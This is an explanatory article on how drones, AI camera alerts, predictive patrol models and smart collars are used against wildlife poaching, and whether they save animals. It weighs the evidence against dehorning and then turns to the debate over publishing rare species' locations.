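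The company argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected the pin as speech. A district court dismissed the case, holding that the law regulated flying and left people free to share locations. The appeals court, whose opinion is reproduced in FindLaw's *Yoder v. Bowen*, accepted that flying the drone and creating the location information were inseparable, so the ban did burden speech. But it considered the burden incidental and upheld the ban because protecting Michigan's wildlife would be harder without it.

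In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Quinio and Matias, 2026), the company's lawyers asked the Supreme Court whether the First Amendment protects the means of creating speech that isn't political. Michigan replied that the appeals court had already answered yes, and that the company had lost for a different reason. According to Law360's *High Court Leaves Intact Mich. Drone Hunting Restrictions*, the Supreme Court declined the case in June 2026, so the ban stands. The refusal isn't a ruling on the argument and doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

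Michigan's ban survived because it applies to the flight, whatever the pilot does with the information. An American law against publishing a rare animal's coordinates would restrict the information itself, so courts would probably examine it more strictly.

### Rangers' drones

Watching thermal video all night is tiring, and people miss things. In 2018 Elizabeth Bondi and her colleagues described SPOT (Systematic Poacher Detector), which used a neural network to draw boxes around people and animals in a drone's thermal video in near real time. The team tested it on old recordings and then in the field with the people who flew the drones, and planned to use it more widely in a national park in Botswana. SPOT made automatic detection practical, but the tests didn't measure whether rangers caught more poachers.

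Drones are now part of ordinary ranger work in Kenya. Rangers in the Maasai Mara reserve fly three, one with a thermal camera for night work, according to Xinhua's *Drones, cameras sharpen wildlife protection in Kenya's Maasai Mara* (2026). If a suspect runs, the pilot can follow him and tell the rangers on the ground where he is. One ranger used a drone to find a rhino that nobody had seen for years. Anyone else with the same drone, including a poacher, might have found it too. Victor Matsanza, head of conservation technology at the Kenya Wildlife Service, told China Daily that AI and drones were now used across the service's operations.

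Most evidence of what drones achieve comes from single incidents. In ADF's *AI-powered drones lift anti-poaching efforts to new heights* (2025), Damien Mander of the International Anti-Poaching Foundation recalls a drone finding the embers of a poachers' campfire early one morning. He wondered how long it would have taken to find the hidden camp without it. A week earlier, a similar raid had ended in a gunfight that wounded a ranger and a poacher. The article also reports that poaching fell after rangers noticed 55 intruders in a month, but the rangers noticed them by monitoring a trail, so the figure doesn't measure what drones achieved.

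Two British cases are better documented, though the animals were common. In April 2024 a police community support officer in County Durham noticed a car parked in a farmer's gateway and launched a drone. It filmed two men with dogs 1.5 kilometres away and recorded one of them releasing a dog that chased a deer, according to Durham Police's *Force drone catches poachers in act* (2025). FarmingUK's *Volunteer drones expose catapult-wielding poachers on farmland* (2026) reports that volunteers' drones in Hampshire filmed people driving across private farmland and shooting at pheasants with catapults, and that police traced the driver.

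In the Durham case, the parked car was as important as the drone. The officer knew from it when and where to look, so he had a few fields to search instead of a county. In a large park, a tip or a patrol's report of footprints could narrow the search in the same way.

Drones can also find people who have done nothing wrong, because a thermal camera can't distinguish a poacher from a herder looking for a lost cow. The Pulitzer Center's *The War on Poaching Has Gone Full Tech Dystopia* (2026) reports that people have turned conservation surveillance against local residents, with consequences ranging from harassment to physical violence, and that the technology may not be working. Rangers who rely on residents for tips could lose more information than the drones provide if residents stop helping them.

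### Detecting a poacher's drone

Rangers can use thermal cameras to look for drones as well as people, but the cameras detect drones poorly. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested a family of fast detection models on several public datasets. Even the best version missed more than 40 percent of the drones. It did worst with very small targets, cluttered urban backgrounds and thermal crossover, when a drone and its background are at similar temperatures. A savanna has less clutter than a city, but distant drones would still be hard to detect there because they appear so small. The choice of training images affected the results more than the size or generation of the model, so a park would probably need to train a model on recordings from its own landscape.

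Finding the pilot is a separate task from detecting the drone, because the pilot may be far away. People also can't shoot down a drone that worries them. WFIU and WTIU report that Indiana residents who asked the police about doing so learned that it was illegal.

A ban on private drone flights may help more than a better detector. Kenya prohibits tourists from flying drones in national parks and reserves, and researchers need special permits, according to the University of Oxford. Kenya introduced the rule to spare animals stress, but it also lets rangers check an unknown drone against a short list of permitted flights. Where anyone may fly, it is harder to tell whether a drone belongs to a poacher or a photographer.

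### Who gains more?

A drone offers poachers and rangers the same view, but they need different things from it.

| | Poacher | Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Area to search | A place he chooses, often one he already knows | Anywhere a poacher might enter, unless there is a tip |
| Target | Any suitable animal | A particular person, who may be hiding |
| Cost | One drone, bought online | Drones, trained pilots and a team ready to respond |
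| Legality | Usually illegal, which may not deter him | Legal with permission, but subject to privacy and flight rules |
| After a detection | He has to reach the animal | A patrol has to reach the person safely and collect evidence |

The largest difference is that rangers have to get a patrol to the person their drone finds. Suppose the drone has a 30-minute battery, finds a suspect 15 minutes into its flight and needs five minutes to fly home. It can stay overhead for only ten minutes. If the patrol is 40 minutes away, other drones would have to track the suspect for the remaining 30. The Maasai Mara's rangers have three drones but only one thermal camera, so they could not do this in the dark. If they lost sight of a man walking at 4 kilometres an hour for those 30 minutes, they would need about seven more flights to search everywhere he could have reached.

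Karanja similarly argues in *Drones, AI, and the Missing Operational Readiness Link in African Wildlife Conservation* that African conservation groups have plenty of drones but often lack the means to act on what the drones detect. A park with one night patrol might gain more from a second patrol than from a second drone.

Comparing the prices of drones and helicopters can be misleading, because only the helicopter can carry rangers to the poacher. The Uganda Wildlife Authority wants $2.6 million for a helicopter to monitor its parks, according to Oxpeckers' *The tech inside Uganda's militarised conservation state*. That would buy more than 430 thermal drones at an assumed price of $6,000 each.

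## Does AI reduce poaching?

AI systems have helped rangers find traps and catch armed intruders, but none of the trials described here measured how many animals the systems saved. The best evidence of a fall in poaching comes from cutting off rhinos' horns, which doesn't require AI.

### Four outcomes that reports often merge

A detection means that a ranger or a device noticed a person, a gunshot or a trap. An arrest means that officers caught a suspect. A removed snare is a wire noose that can no longer catch anything. An animal saved is one that would have died without the system, and nobody can count these directly. Researchers have to estimate them:

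animals saved = deaths expected without the system − deaths with it

Detections, arrests and snare removals can all rise even if no animals are saved. A park that doubles its cameras will probably detect more people, even if it detects no more poachers. A gang may replace an arrested man within a week, and a poacher can replace a snare for the price of some wire. A fall in detections is also ambiguous, because poachers may have given up or learned where the cameras are.

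Fergus and colleagues report that alerts from Conservation AI, their former camera-trap platform, led to prison sentences for poaching pangolins in Uganda and badgers in the United Kingdom. The convictions show that the alerts helped the police, but they don't show whether fewer pangolins or badgers died.

### Predicting where poachers will go

The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) uses past patrol records to predict where rangers will find poaching. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes a version for two national parks in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia.

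The researchers divide a park into squares 1 kilometre across and time into periods of two or three months. For each square, they give the model the terrain, the density of animals, the distance to rivers, roads and villages, and how far rangers patrolled there in the previous period. They label the square 1 if rangers found signs of poaching, such as snares, cartridges or carcasses, and 0 if they didn't. The model learns which conditions are associated with signs of poaching and produces a risk map.

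The zeros are unreliable. A snare proves that someone was poaching, but a zero may only mean that the rangers missed the snare or hardly visited. What the records contain is:

P(recorded poaching) = P(poaching) × P(rangers find it, if it is there)

Suppose poachers set snares in each of two squares in 20 percent of periods. Rangers patrol one square heavily and find the snares half the time, but pass quickly through the other and find them 5 percent of the time. They would record poaching in 10 percent of periods in the first square and 1 percent in the second. A model that didn't correct for this difference in detection would rate the first square ten times as risky. Managers would then send more patrols there, and the additional snares they found would seem to confirm the mistaken rating.

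To reduce this bias, Xu and colleagues train a series of models. Each model's training data includes every square where rangers found poaching, but leaves out squares where they found none after patrolling less than a set distance. That distance increases from one model to the next. The software then combines the models' predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this raised the score on past data by an average of 0.1, to about 0.7 in the Ugandan parks.

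The software also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and its route planner avoids uncertain squares. This makes sense for a park with few rangers that wants to find as many snares as possible. But it keeps rangers out of the places where they have the least data, so the gaps in the records remain. Xu and colleagues point out that a park could instead send some patrols to the uncertain squares to fill those gaps.

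They also write that allowing for uncertainty increases the detection of snares by an average of 30 percent. That figure comes from a computer comparison of patrol plans, not from snares that rangers found. The comparison scored the plans with the same formula that the winning plans were designed to maximise.

The field tests are better evidence. The researchers chose areas that rangers had rarely patrolled, sorted them into high, medium and low risk, and did not tell the rangers which was which. The table shows how many of the patrolled squares had signs of poaching. The last column divides that number by the distance patrolled.

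| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk | Squares with poaching per 100 km (high, medium, low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Uganda, late 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 | 8, 16, 16 |
| Murchison Falls, early 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 | 9, 8, 2 |
| Srepok, Cambodia, December 2018 to January 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 | 13, 4, 0 |
| Srepok, February to March 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | None | 10, 3, 0 |

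In every test, rangers found poaching in a larger share of the high-risk squares. But in Uganda they patrolled those squares more heavily, probably because they already suspected them. In the first Ugandan test, they covered about 4 kilometres per high-risk square and 1.3 per low-risk square, and the low-risk squares had more finds per kilometre. This measure somewhat understates poaching in heavily patrolled squares, since each square counts only once however many snares it holds. The Cambodian tests are more convincing because rangers found no poaching in the low-risk squares despite spending about as much effort there as in the high-risk ones.

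Rangers in Srepok also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with the usual 200 or 300. Xu and colleagues say each snare could kill an animal. The model probably contributed to the increase, but the comparison has no control group, and the sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016. The rangers found poaching in 32 squares that month, while the table lists only 19 for the whole two-month test, so some of it must have been outside the test areas. They also saw three groups of poachers but caught none of them.

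These tests show that the model can distinguish riskier places from safer ones. To find out whether using it saves animals, a park could have rangers follow the model's routes in some randomly chosen districts and their own routes in others. Separate teams could then search both groups of districts for snares and carcasses.

### Camera alerts

TrailGuard AI is a camera about the size of a large marker pen that rangers can hide above eye level beside a trail. A chip inside runs a model that checks each picture for people and chosen species. The camera sends a picture only if the model detects one of these with enough confidence, which saves battery power and spares rangers thousands of photographs of moving leaves.

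*Mitigating human–wildlife conflict and monitoring endangered tigers* (Dertien, Negi and colleagues, 2023) reports the first trials in India. The team included the camera's inventor and staff of the company that trained its models. In 2022 they placed 12 cameras in a forest corridor between two tiger reserves, for 591 camera-nights. Eight of the cameras detected tigers, with 61 detections in total, and the alerts arrived in 30 to 42 seconds.

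Seven cameras then operated in Dudhwa Tiger Reserve, near the border with Nepal, for about 705 camera-days. One camera photographed the same group of poachers on two dates, carrying a gun and knives. The second time, one of them also had a dead deer, so the first alert had not prevented another hunt. The authorities identified the men from the pictures and were still investigating when the article appeared.

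Dertien and colleagues call the tiger detector extremely accurate because its median confidence was 0.988, but confidence is the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. The article does not give a false-alarm rate. Such a rate would not measure the more common problem with alerts about people, which is that the model correctly detects people who may not be poachers. Three of the cameras near villages sent daily alerts showing residents grazing cattle or collecting forest products, and someone had to decide whether they were poachers.

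A published false-alarm rate can also be hard to interpret. Wilson Center's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Combat Wildlife Crime* gives a rate of 0.337 percent for a different system, which monitors the Brazilian rainforest for gunshots and chainsaws, without stating what it is a percentage of. If it is a share of alerts, rangers would almost never make a wasted trip, but if it is a share of minutes recorded, each microphone would send about five false alarms a day.

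The largest numbers of arrests come from Similipal Tiger Reserve in eastern India. WebJosh's *AI-fit cameras in Similipal Tiger Reserve send poaching plummeting*, a repost from the newspaper The Hindu, reports that 100 to 150 cameras helped officials arrest 96 poachers and seize more than 86 guns in ten months. The New Indian Express' *AI cameras bring down poaching in Similipal* (2025) cites a forest department study that counted just over 40 arrests. The two counts may cover different periods, since more than 40 of the 96 arrests happened in a single month. Arrests alone can't show that poaching fell, although both headlines say it did.

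Individual cases show the cameras' contribution more clearly. At 1:35 one morning in March, staff received a photograph of someone moving through the forest. A team hid nearby and caught one suspect as he tried to run, according to OrissaPost's *AI trap helps arrest poacher in Similipal*. In February 2026, cameras detected a large group entering at night with hunting equipment. Staff from three forest ranges and a special tiger protection force chased them for hours, and 39 people surrendered with nine guns, ThePrint reported. The February case is the best evidence that alerts have prevented killing, because officers intervened while the group was still in the forest. It also shows that a successful response can require many staff.

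Other arrests came only after an animal had died. Odisha Today's *AI Cameras Help Nab Four Poachers In Similipal Sanctuary* (2025) describes a case that began as an investigation of an "unnatural death". Officers used the cameras' pictures to identify four suspects, obtained a search warrant and found guns and bows in their homes. Arrests like these may still prevent future poaching.

### Can smart collars take credit for the fall in rhino poaching?

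*South African AI Collars Now on 2,000 Animals* (Whitehead, August 2026) put the growth of one company's smart collars and a 16 percent fall in rhino poaching in the same headline. The RhinoWatch collar goes around a rhino's foot. An early version reported every 6.5 seconds whether the animal was standing, walking or lying down, according to Stellenbosch University, where its inventor, SP le Roux, worked on it. Software compares this with the rhino's normal behaviour, because a rhino that suddenly runs or lies still for too long may have encountered a poacher.

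The current system sends a grey, amber or red alert depending on how closely the behaviour resembles a poaching incident. The anti-poaching team can then send a thermal drone to check. Tourism Update's *AI collars strengthen anti-poaching efforts* reports le Roux's own figures of more than 60 reserves and nearly 2,000 deployments. The company has also adapted the collars for elephants and pangolins, so some of these deployments may not be on rhinos.

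Rhino poaching in South Africa did fall by 16 percent, from 420 rhinos killed in 2024 to 352 in 2025, according to the Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment's *Minister Willie Aucamp on 16% decline in rhino poaching*. But the announcement doesn't mention collars. It attributes the improvement at Hluhluwe-iMfolozi, a park in KwaZulu-Natal province, to dehorning, new cameras and sensors, polygraph tests for the park's enforcement staff and closer cooperation with private rhino owners.

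That park accounts for the whole national fall. Its losses dropped by 135, from 198 to 63, while Kruger's rose by 87 and those in the rest of the country fell by 20. To credit the collars with the fall, we would need to know which reserves had them in 2024 and 2025, when each reserve got them, and whether poaching fell more there than in similar reserves without them. None of the reports gives that comparison.

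Poaching can also fall quickly for other reasons. Namibia lost 91 rhinos to poaching in 2024 and 43 in 2025 (The Namibian, 2026), a fall of 53 percent. In 2026, le Roux's company listed Namibia as interested in the collars, not as already using them.

The collars may still reduce poaching, since a red alert could save a rhino if it brings a patrol before the shooting starts. The reserves' logs should record how often that has happened, how often the alert came after the shot, and how many red alerts were false alarms caused by two bulls fighting.

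### What dehorning achieved that detection did not

*Dehorning reduces rhino poaching* (Kuiper, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dehorning with ten other measures in 11 reserves in and around Kruger. Poachers killed 1,985 rhinos there between 2017 and 2023, or about 6.5 percent of the population each year. The reserves spent about $74 million on protection from 2017 to 2021. They employed more than 500 anti-poaching rangers, installed 671 cameras to detect poachers, used tracking dogs and aircraft, and gave staff 5,562 polygraph tests. Eight of the reserves also dehorned a total of 2,284 rhinos.

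To dehorn a rhino, a veterinarian sedates it and saws off both horns above the living tissue. This is painless, but the horns grow back, so the team has to repeat it about every 18 months.

In one of two analyses, the researchers used data from every reserve in every quarter to test whether poaching was lower where each measure was more intense. Dehorning all of a reserve's rhinos was associated with a 75 percent fall in poaching (plausible range 57 to 87 percent). For each of the other ten measures, the range included no effect.

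The other analysis used seven reserves that dehorned nearly all their rhinos within a month or two, on different dates between 2019 and 2022. Poaching fell abruptly after dehorning, by an estimated 78 percent, with a range of 38 to 92 percent. More patrols or a lower horn price could explain the drop only if the change had coincided with dehorning in each reserve. The researchers checked the other measures and found no sudden increase in them at those times.

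Dehorning saved an estimated 70 to 134 rhinos in the following year, cost about $7,100 per rhino saved, and used 1.2 percent of the protection budget.

The cameras, some of which used AI, detected many poachers, and law enforcement as a whole made more than 700 arrests. Yet the researchers found no statistical evidence that these measures reduced poaching. They offer several reasons: horn is so valuable that poor people will risk prison for it, syndicates can recruit new poachers, courts release suspects on bail, and corrupt staff tell gangs where the cameras and rangers are. Even corrupt staff, however, can't help a gang get a full horn from a dehorned rhino.

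A simple model of a poacher's choice shows why a smaller reward can matter more than a larger risk:

expected gain = P(getting the horn) × its value − P(punishment) × the cost of punishment

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a poacher has a 50 percent chance of getting a horn worth 100 units and a 10 percent chance of a punishment as bad to him as losing 200 units. His expected gain is 30. If better cameras double the chance of punishment, his expected gain falls to 10, so he still goes. If dehorning instead cuts the horn's value by 80 percent, he can expect to lose 10. The cameras would barely deter a poacher who expects a bribe to get him released.

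The study can't show whether AI cameras reduce poaching, because its data combined seven kinds of camera. Kuiper and colleagues also warn that the analysis had little power to detect the effects of measures other than dehorning, because managers introduced them without an experimental plan. If managers put cameras where they expected the most poaching, the cameras would look less effective than they were. Dehorning may have worked partly because rangers were still there. The researchers think poachers would probably have kept killing rhinos for their horn stumps if there had been no risk of arrest.

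Poachers still killed 111 dehorned rhinos during the study, nearly all of them in Kruger in 2022 and 2023. At the time, only about half of the park's rhinos had been dehorned in the previous 18 months, and a dehorned rhino there was about as likely to be killed as a horned one. Nelson Mandela University, where Kuiper works, reports that evidence from 2024 and 2025 suggests the problem is growing.

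Most other targets can't be protected this way, since nobody can remove the valuable part of an orchid or a gecko. Other methods can still make poaching less rewarding. Kuiper and colleagues cite an example from Venezuela, where researchers took parrot chicks out of their nests every night and returned them in the morning, and poaching fell sharply.

### Does the poaching just move?

A measure that drives poachers from one park to another, an effect called displacement, may save no animals overall. Poaching seems to have shifted in both directions between South Africa's two main rhino parks. In 2022 the environment minister said poaching was moving away from Kruger to private reserves and KwaZulu-Natal, according to the Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment's *Forestry, Fisheries and Environment on rhino poached in South Africa*. The table combines the 2023 figures from the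 department's *Forestry, Fisheries and Environment on rhino poaching* with those for 2024 and 2025.

| Year | Kruger | Hluhluwe-iMfolozi | All of South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78 | 307 | 499 |
| 2024 | 88 | 198 | 420 |
| 2025 | 175 | 63 | 352 |

Hluhluwe-iMfolozi began its large dehorning programme in 2024, and Kruger's losses doubled the following year. In *S. Africa's rhino conservation gains highlight need for sustained protection* (Ncube, 2026), Donovan Jooste, a rhino project manager at the conservation organisation African Parks, says the contrast shows how mobile and adaptive criminal networks are. The contrast could also have other causes, such as the corrupt employees whom investigators blamed in Kruger.

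Even if displacement explains all of Kruger's increase, it was only partial, because the two parks' combined losses fell from 385 rhinos in 2023 to 286 in 2024 and 238 in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, losses fell again in KwaZulu-Natal, from 67 to 29, and slightly in Kruger, from 123 to 114, according to *SA’s rhinos population rises by nearly 5% in 2025* (Bega, 2026). Losses in two other provinces rose by a combined 16 rhinos, which might be displacement on a smaller scale.

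The same problem affects any evaluation of AI cameras. If armed groups left Similipal for a neighbouring forest without cameras, the reserve's figures would improve while more animals were killed in that forest. An evaluation therefore also has to count deaths in the surrounding area.

Poachers can also adapt without leaving an area. Dertien and colleagues expect them to avoid a trail once they learn it has a camera, which is why the cameras are small and hidden. Namibia's environment minister, Indileni Daniel, said that criminals sometimes adapt "faster than our systems do".

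### Does the poacher or the ranger have the advantage?

On any one night, the poacher has the same advantage over cameras and patrols as he has over rangers' drones: he chooses the place, and rangers have to reach him as well as detect him. Srepok's 72 rangers patrolled in teams of eight, so each team had nearly 480 square kilometres to cover. For a camera alert, the chance of stopping him is:

P(stopped) = P(detected) × P(someone reads the alert in time) × P(a patrol reaches him in time)

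If these chances were 50, 80 and 25 percent, rangers would stop one trip in ten. Perfect detection would raise that to one in five, and tripling the chance that a patrol arrives in time would raise it to three in ten.

Repeated trips can shift the advantage to rangers, because a poacher has to escape every time. If rangers stop one trip in ten, he will complete an average of nine trips before they stop him. If he kills a rhino on 30 percent of those trips, he will kill an average of 2.7 rhinos. If rangers stop three trips in ten, that average falls to 0.7. However, if a syndicate replaces each man who is arrested, each new man will kill the same number on average.

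Unlike poachers, rangers can also combine years of patrol records from a whole park, share pictures with the police and ask a court for a warrant. In Similipal, for example, a man who outran the patrol could still be arrested in a raid on his house because a camera had photographed his face. A poacher can't openly pool information with rival gangs, and anyone he asks for help might report him. But if he bribes a member of staff or gets into the rangers' alerts, he can use their pooled data himself.

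The advantage also depends on the species. Most of the systems described here work in places that rangers or residents already patrol. A gecko collector who visits an unguarded cave once will probably never pass a camera, and rangers have only one chance to catch him. Exact location records also help him more than they help most poachers. For species like the gecko, good defensive AI in a national park does little to offset the danger of publishing where the animals live.

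### The cost to rangers and local people

If AI detects more poachers, rangers may confront armed men more often, and more rangers may be hurt. The Wilson Center's article warns that rangers like those in Srepok know their area well but are often poorly trained, equipped and paid. Using a photograph to arrest a suspect at home could be safer than chasing them at night, provided the suspect has been correctly identified.

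People who live near reserves appear in the pictures far more often than poachers do. Many have good reasons to be in the forest, and some live there. The University of Arizona has published testimonies from tribal communities in Similipal, who described officials pressing them to leave without the consent that Indian law requires. Leaders from the two villages that remain in the core of the reserve called their situation an "open jail". The testimonies are mainly about relocation, so they don't show how the cameras affected residents. But where officials already want residents to leave, an alert for "a person in the forest" could be used against someone walking home.

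Dertien and colleagues acknowledge that hiding cameras from residents raises ethical questions, which they say researchers usually ignore. They recommend keeping cameras secret where there are few people and poaching is the main threat. Where many people live alongside tigers, they recommend telling residents about the cameras, paying a local person to look after them, and warning residents when a tiger is near. Dudhwa has a serious poaching threat and many people living nearby, so its managers can't fully follow both recommendations. They could at least tell villagers that cameras exist without revealing where, delete pictures of innocent people, and record how often an alert leads officers to stop an innocent person.

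## When does secrecy do more harm than publication?

Keeping a species' location secret hides it from planners, land managers and funding agencies as well as poachers. A road builder who doesn't know a rare plant is there may bulldoze it. Secrecy helps a species only if poachers threaten it more than uninformed people do. In 2017, ecologists debated in the journal *Science* how often that is true.

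### The "Do not publish" debate

In May of that year, Lindenmayer and Scheele urged biologists to unlearn parts of a publishing culture more than 400 years old. They argued that calls for better regulation and law enforcement had achieved little, so scientists couldn't rely on either to protect a species once its location was public. Leaving out the coordinates requires no new law and protects the species immediately. Archaeologists and palaeontologists had long restricted what they published about site locations, and the journal *Zootaxa* had begun to print descriptions of new species without locations.

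The essay is more moderate than its title. Lindenmayer and Scheele wanted scientists to report discoveries to government agencies, and people with a legitimate need for the data to still be able to get it. They suggested changing research permits so that records of endangered species no longer go straight into public atlases, as their own worm-lizard records had. They also accepted that secrecy has drawbacks, since public records help people challenge developments that threaten a species and let other scientists check the work.

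Seven weeks later, Andrew Lowe of the University of Adelaide and 22 co-signatories replied in a letter to *Science*. Lowe and three co-signatories expanded on the argument in an article republished by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They wrote that the usual problem for threatened species is too little information, and that more than 150 species in New South Wales had missed out on conservation funding because of it. Determined collectors can learn locations from trade websites, pet clubs and social media, so scientists' silence might not stop them.

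Lowe and his colleagues therefore recommended putting exact records in secure databases. Staff at AEKOS, an Australian portal for ecological data, flag sensitive records early, then blur them, release them only with the owner's approval, or embargo them for up to two years.

The 150 species are weaker evidence against secrecy than they seem, because the article doesn't explain why the information was missing. A species that nobody has surveyed and a species whose finder has kept quiet both lack records, but more open publishing would help only the second.

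Many of the signatories worked for governments and databases that already had policies like the ones they recommended. They knew the systems well but also had an interest in defending them. Lindenmayer called the policies "ineffective and simply not working" in *Responsible data publishing*, a newsletter article from TERN, the research network that runs AEKOS. He said his daughter had needed about half an hour to find location data on almost 30 of Australia's most poachable species. This was one informal search, and he didn't say how exact the locations were. But it tested what a stranger can find, which no one can learn by reading a policy.

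Both sides would hide the exact locations of highly collectable species from the public but share them with managers. In 62 earlier interviews described in GBIF's guide, zoologists and archaeologists generally preferred the same compromise. The two sides disagree mostly about who should hide the locations. An author who keeps the coordinates in a notebook doesn't have to trust a database's staff to notice that a species is sensitive, but managers may lose the record when the author retires. A database can keep the record for decades, though one mistake by its staff could expose it.

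Bryan Stuart, who described the Laotian newt, thinks withholding locations can only be "a temporary measure", because they also leak through museum collections. According to Serpent Research, he would rather scientists worked with conservation managers so that protection is in place when the research is published, though he admits this won't always succeed. On his view, secrecy is useful mainly when people use the time to arrange that protection.

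### What does secrecy cost?

In late 2016, ecologists searched a former army site in western Sydney for an endangered shrub. They found about 370 plants of a related species, *Hibbertia fumana*, which botanists had last recorded in 1823 and believed extinct. A developer planned to build a freight terminal there. On 12 December the state's planning commission approved the first stage, and its report didn't mention the plant. Four days later, too late to affect the approval, scientists advising the state provisionally listed the plant as critically endangered.

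Insiders alleged that staff at the state environment office had been ordered to keep the find secret until the approval came through, according to the Crookwell Gazette's *Something very dodgy extinct plant found after hub approved*. The minister at the time said neither he nor his office had given or known of any such order. The Guardian's *Plant thought extinct for 200 years sparks legal action against Sydney development* (2017) reported that residents appealed against the approval in court.

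The case shows that a difference of a few days can determine whether planners can use a record. If the insiders were right, it also shows that officials can keep a species secret for reasons unrelated to poaching. It doesn't prove that secrecy destroyed habitat. Officials and the developer said that every known plant was outside the building site, on adjacent land proposed for conservation. Opponents doubted that this would be enough, and the state's scientific committee expected infrastructure work in the area to cause further habitat loss.

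Some botanists have used publicity to defend a plant's habitat. *Naming the menagerie* describes how the discoverers of a Colombian palm named it *Aiphanes argos* after Grupo Argos, a company that planned a hydroelectric dam that would have flooded more than 90 percent of the palm's habitat. The name helped cause an uproar in the press, and the company never built the dam, though nobody can tell how much the name contributed. Publicity can also backfire, as it did when Australian landholders cleared rare vegetation after a government report mapped it.

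Shared records also help assessors judge which species are in danger. *A decision tree for assessing the risks and benefits of publishing biodiversity data* (Tulloch, Auerbach and colleagues, 2018) cites reassessments of birds found only in Bolivia or Australia. Without records shared by researchers, the status of up to two-thirds of those birds would have remained uncertain. A species with an uncertain status can easily miss out on legal protection and funding.

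Researchers have more carefully measured the harm secrecy does to species distribution models. If a platform moves a pond frog's record to a random point in a cell 20 kilometres across, the point may fall on a hillside, and the model will wrongly associate the frog with hillsides.

*Impact of obscured data on species distribution models* (2025) describes a direct test in South Korea. The researchers collected original records of an endangered frog, turtle and lizard, uploaded them to iNaturalist and compared the originals with the obscured versions. The obscured points fell at different elevations and in different habitats, and models built from them predicted different ranges.

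*Well-intentioned initiatives hinder understanding biodiversity conservation* (Contreras-Díaz, Nori and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of obscuring a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the records of three amphibians from central Argentina. The resulting models were misleading even when few records were obscured. The problem could affect much research, because iNaturalist has supplied most of GBIF's records of threatened vertebrates since 2011.

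Using a coarser map doesn't make up for obscured locations. *Positional errors in species distribution modelling are not overcome by the coarser grains of analysis* reports tests on simulated species with 49 combinations of location error and map resolution. The models got worse as the errors grew, and coarser maps didn't improve them. Modellers can instead drop the obscured records, since iNaturalist publishes how inaccurate each location is, but for a rare species this may leave hardly any records.

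Many researchers may not know that they need to do either. The Korean team looked at 170 published papers that used iNaturalist records and found that only four mentioned obscuring. The other 166 aren't necessarily wrong, since some may have covered species whose locations iNaturalist doesn't hide, or dropped the imprecise points without saying so. Most of this harm would also disappear if approved scientists could easily get exact records, so it is a better argument for improving access than for making every exact location public.

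Tulloch and colleagues also warn that agencies may waste money repeating other organisations' surveys. This seems likely, and a second survey might also trample the habitat, but they don't estimate how often surveys are duplicated. An agency could find out by checking its recent surveys against those organisations' restricted records.

### A decision tree

The 2008 version of GBIF's guide helped data holders decide how much to blur a record, but Tulloch and colleagues objected that it left out the benefits of publishing. Their decision tree covers both the risks and the benefits. The team included people from both sides of the 2017 debate. Anita Smyth and Glenda Wardle had signed Lowe's letter, and Glenn Ehmke had helped write the reply, *Publish openly but responsibly* (Lindenmayer, Ehmke and Scheele, 2017).

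A scientist using the tree first considers whether people might visit the site to take the species, as with rhinos, or only to see it, as with whale sharks. The next step is to judge whether publication would increase the danger. It wouldn't if the location were already well known or nobody could get there. If the danger would increase, the scientist checks whether a fence, a closed area or some other measure limits the harm or could limit it. The recommendation is to hide the species' name, its exact location or both only if none of these conditions makes publication safe. The table shows the result for several of the team's examples.

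| Example | Situation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Coelacanth, South Africa | Valuable to collectors, but lives in deep caves and is in more danger from fishing nets | Publish |
| Vangunu giant rat | Taking and disturbance by visitors are not the main threats | Publish |
| Night parrot, Australia | A closed area now keeps visitors away | Publish, after an earlier period of secrecy |
| *Rafflesia*, Malaysia | Visitors could damage it | Hide the name or the location |
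| Fish spawning grounds in international waters | Valuable, overfished and almost impossible to close off | Hide the locations, restrict access to the data and monitor the fish |

Tulloch and colleagues' best example of the benefits of publication is the coelacanth, a fish that scientists once thought had been extinct for 60 million years. Divers found some off South Africa in 2000, and publicity about the find helped create marine protected areas and a research programme. A South African scientist told Tulloch and colleagues that the programme has brought in more than $6 million of government money. Few species are as famous, however, and a new gecko would be unlikely to attract nearly as much.

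Lunghi, Corti and colleagues (2019), in *Consider species specialism when publishing datasets*, applied the decision tree to European cave salamanders, which they had studied for years. Its recommendations were to publish the locations without the species' names, or to publish a detailed habitat map. Either would have exposed the salamanders. Anyone who knows the range of each species can work out which one lives in a particular cave, and a good map of suitable caves comes close to showing where the animals live.

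This is a serious fault, but the scientist could fix it by also checking, before releasing anything, whether an outsider could work out the hidden part from the published part. The scientist would have to repeat the check because the answer may change as image geolocation and distribution models improve.

Minderman, Cusack and colleagues raise a different objection in *Decision trees for data publishing may exacerbate conservation conflict* (2019), that people won't agree on the answers. Their example is the hen harrier, a bird of prey that people kill illegally on British land managed for grouse shooting. The law protects harriers but is hard to enforce. At the step about existing protection, one person may answer yes because the law exists and another no because it doesn't work, and the two would reach opposite conclusions. Publishing nest sites could help the killers, but withholding them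 could look authoritarian and lead some people to abandon the discussion. Minderman and colleagues also ask why anyone would need the tree if everybody did agree.

Minderman and colleagues don't describe a conflict that the decision tree has made worse, and people disagreed about harriers before it existed. The tree could even help by showing exactly where people disagree. But Minderman and colleagues are right that a diagram can't settle the argument, and that much depends on who fills it in. They would involve all sides and revise decisions as people respond. This is risky for harriers because some participants may be connected to the killings. The group could avoid that risk by agreeing on rules for sharing data before anyone shows a map of the nests.

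### Putting numbers on the choice

Each step of the tree needs a definite answer, but often nobody knows whether a secret will leak. Ryan, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *The costs and benefits of publicising species discoveries*, propose a score that takes account of this. For each option, such as publishing everything or only the species' name, it is:

score = *B* − *C* − *p* × (*C*ₚ − *C*)

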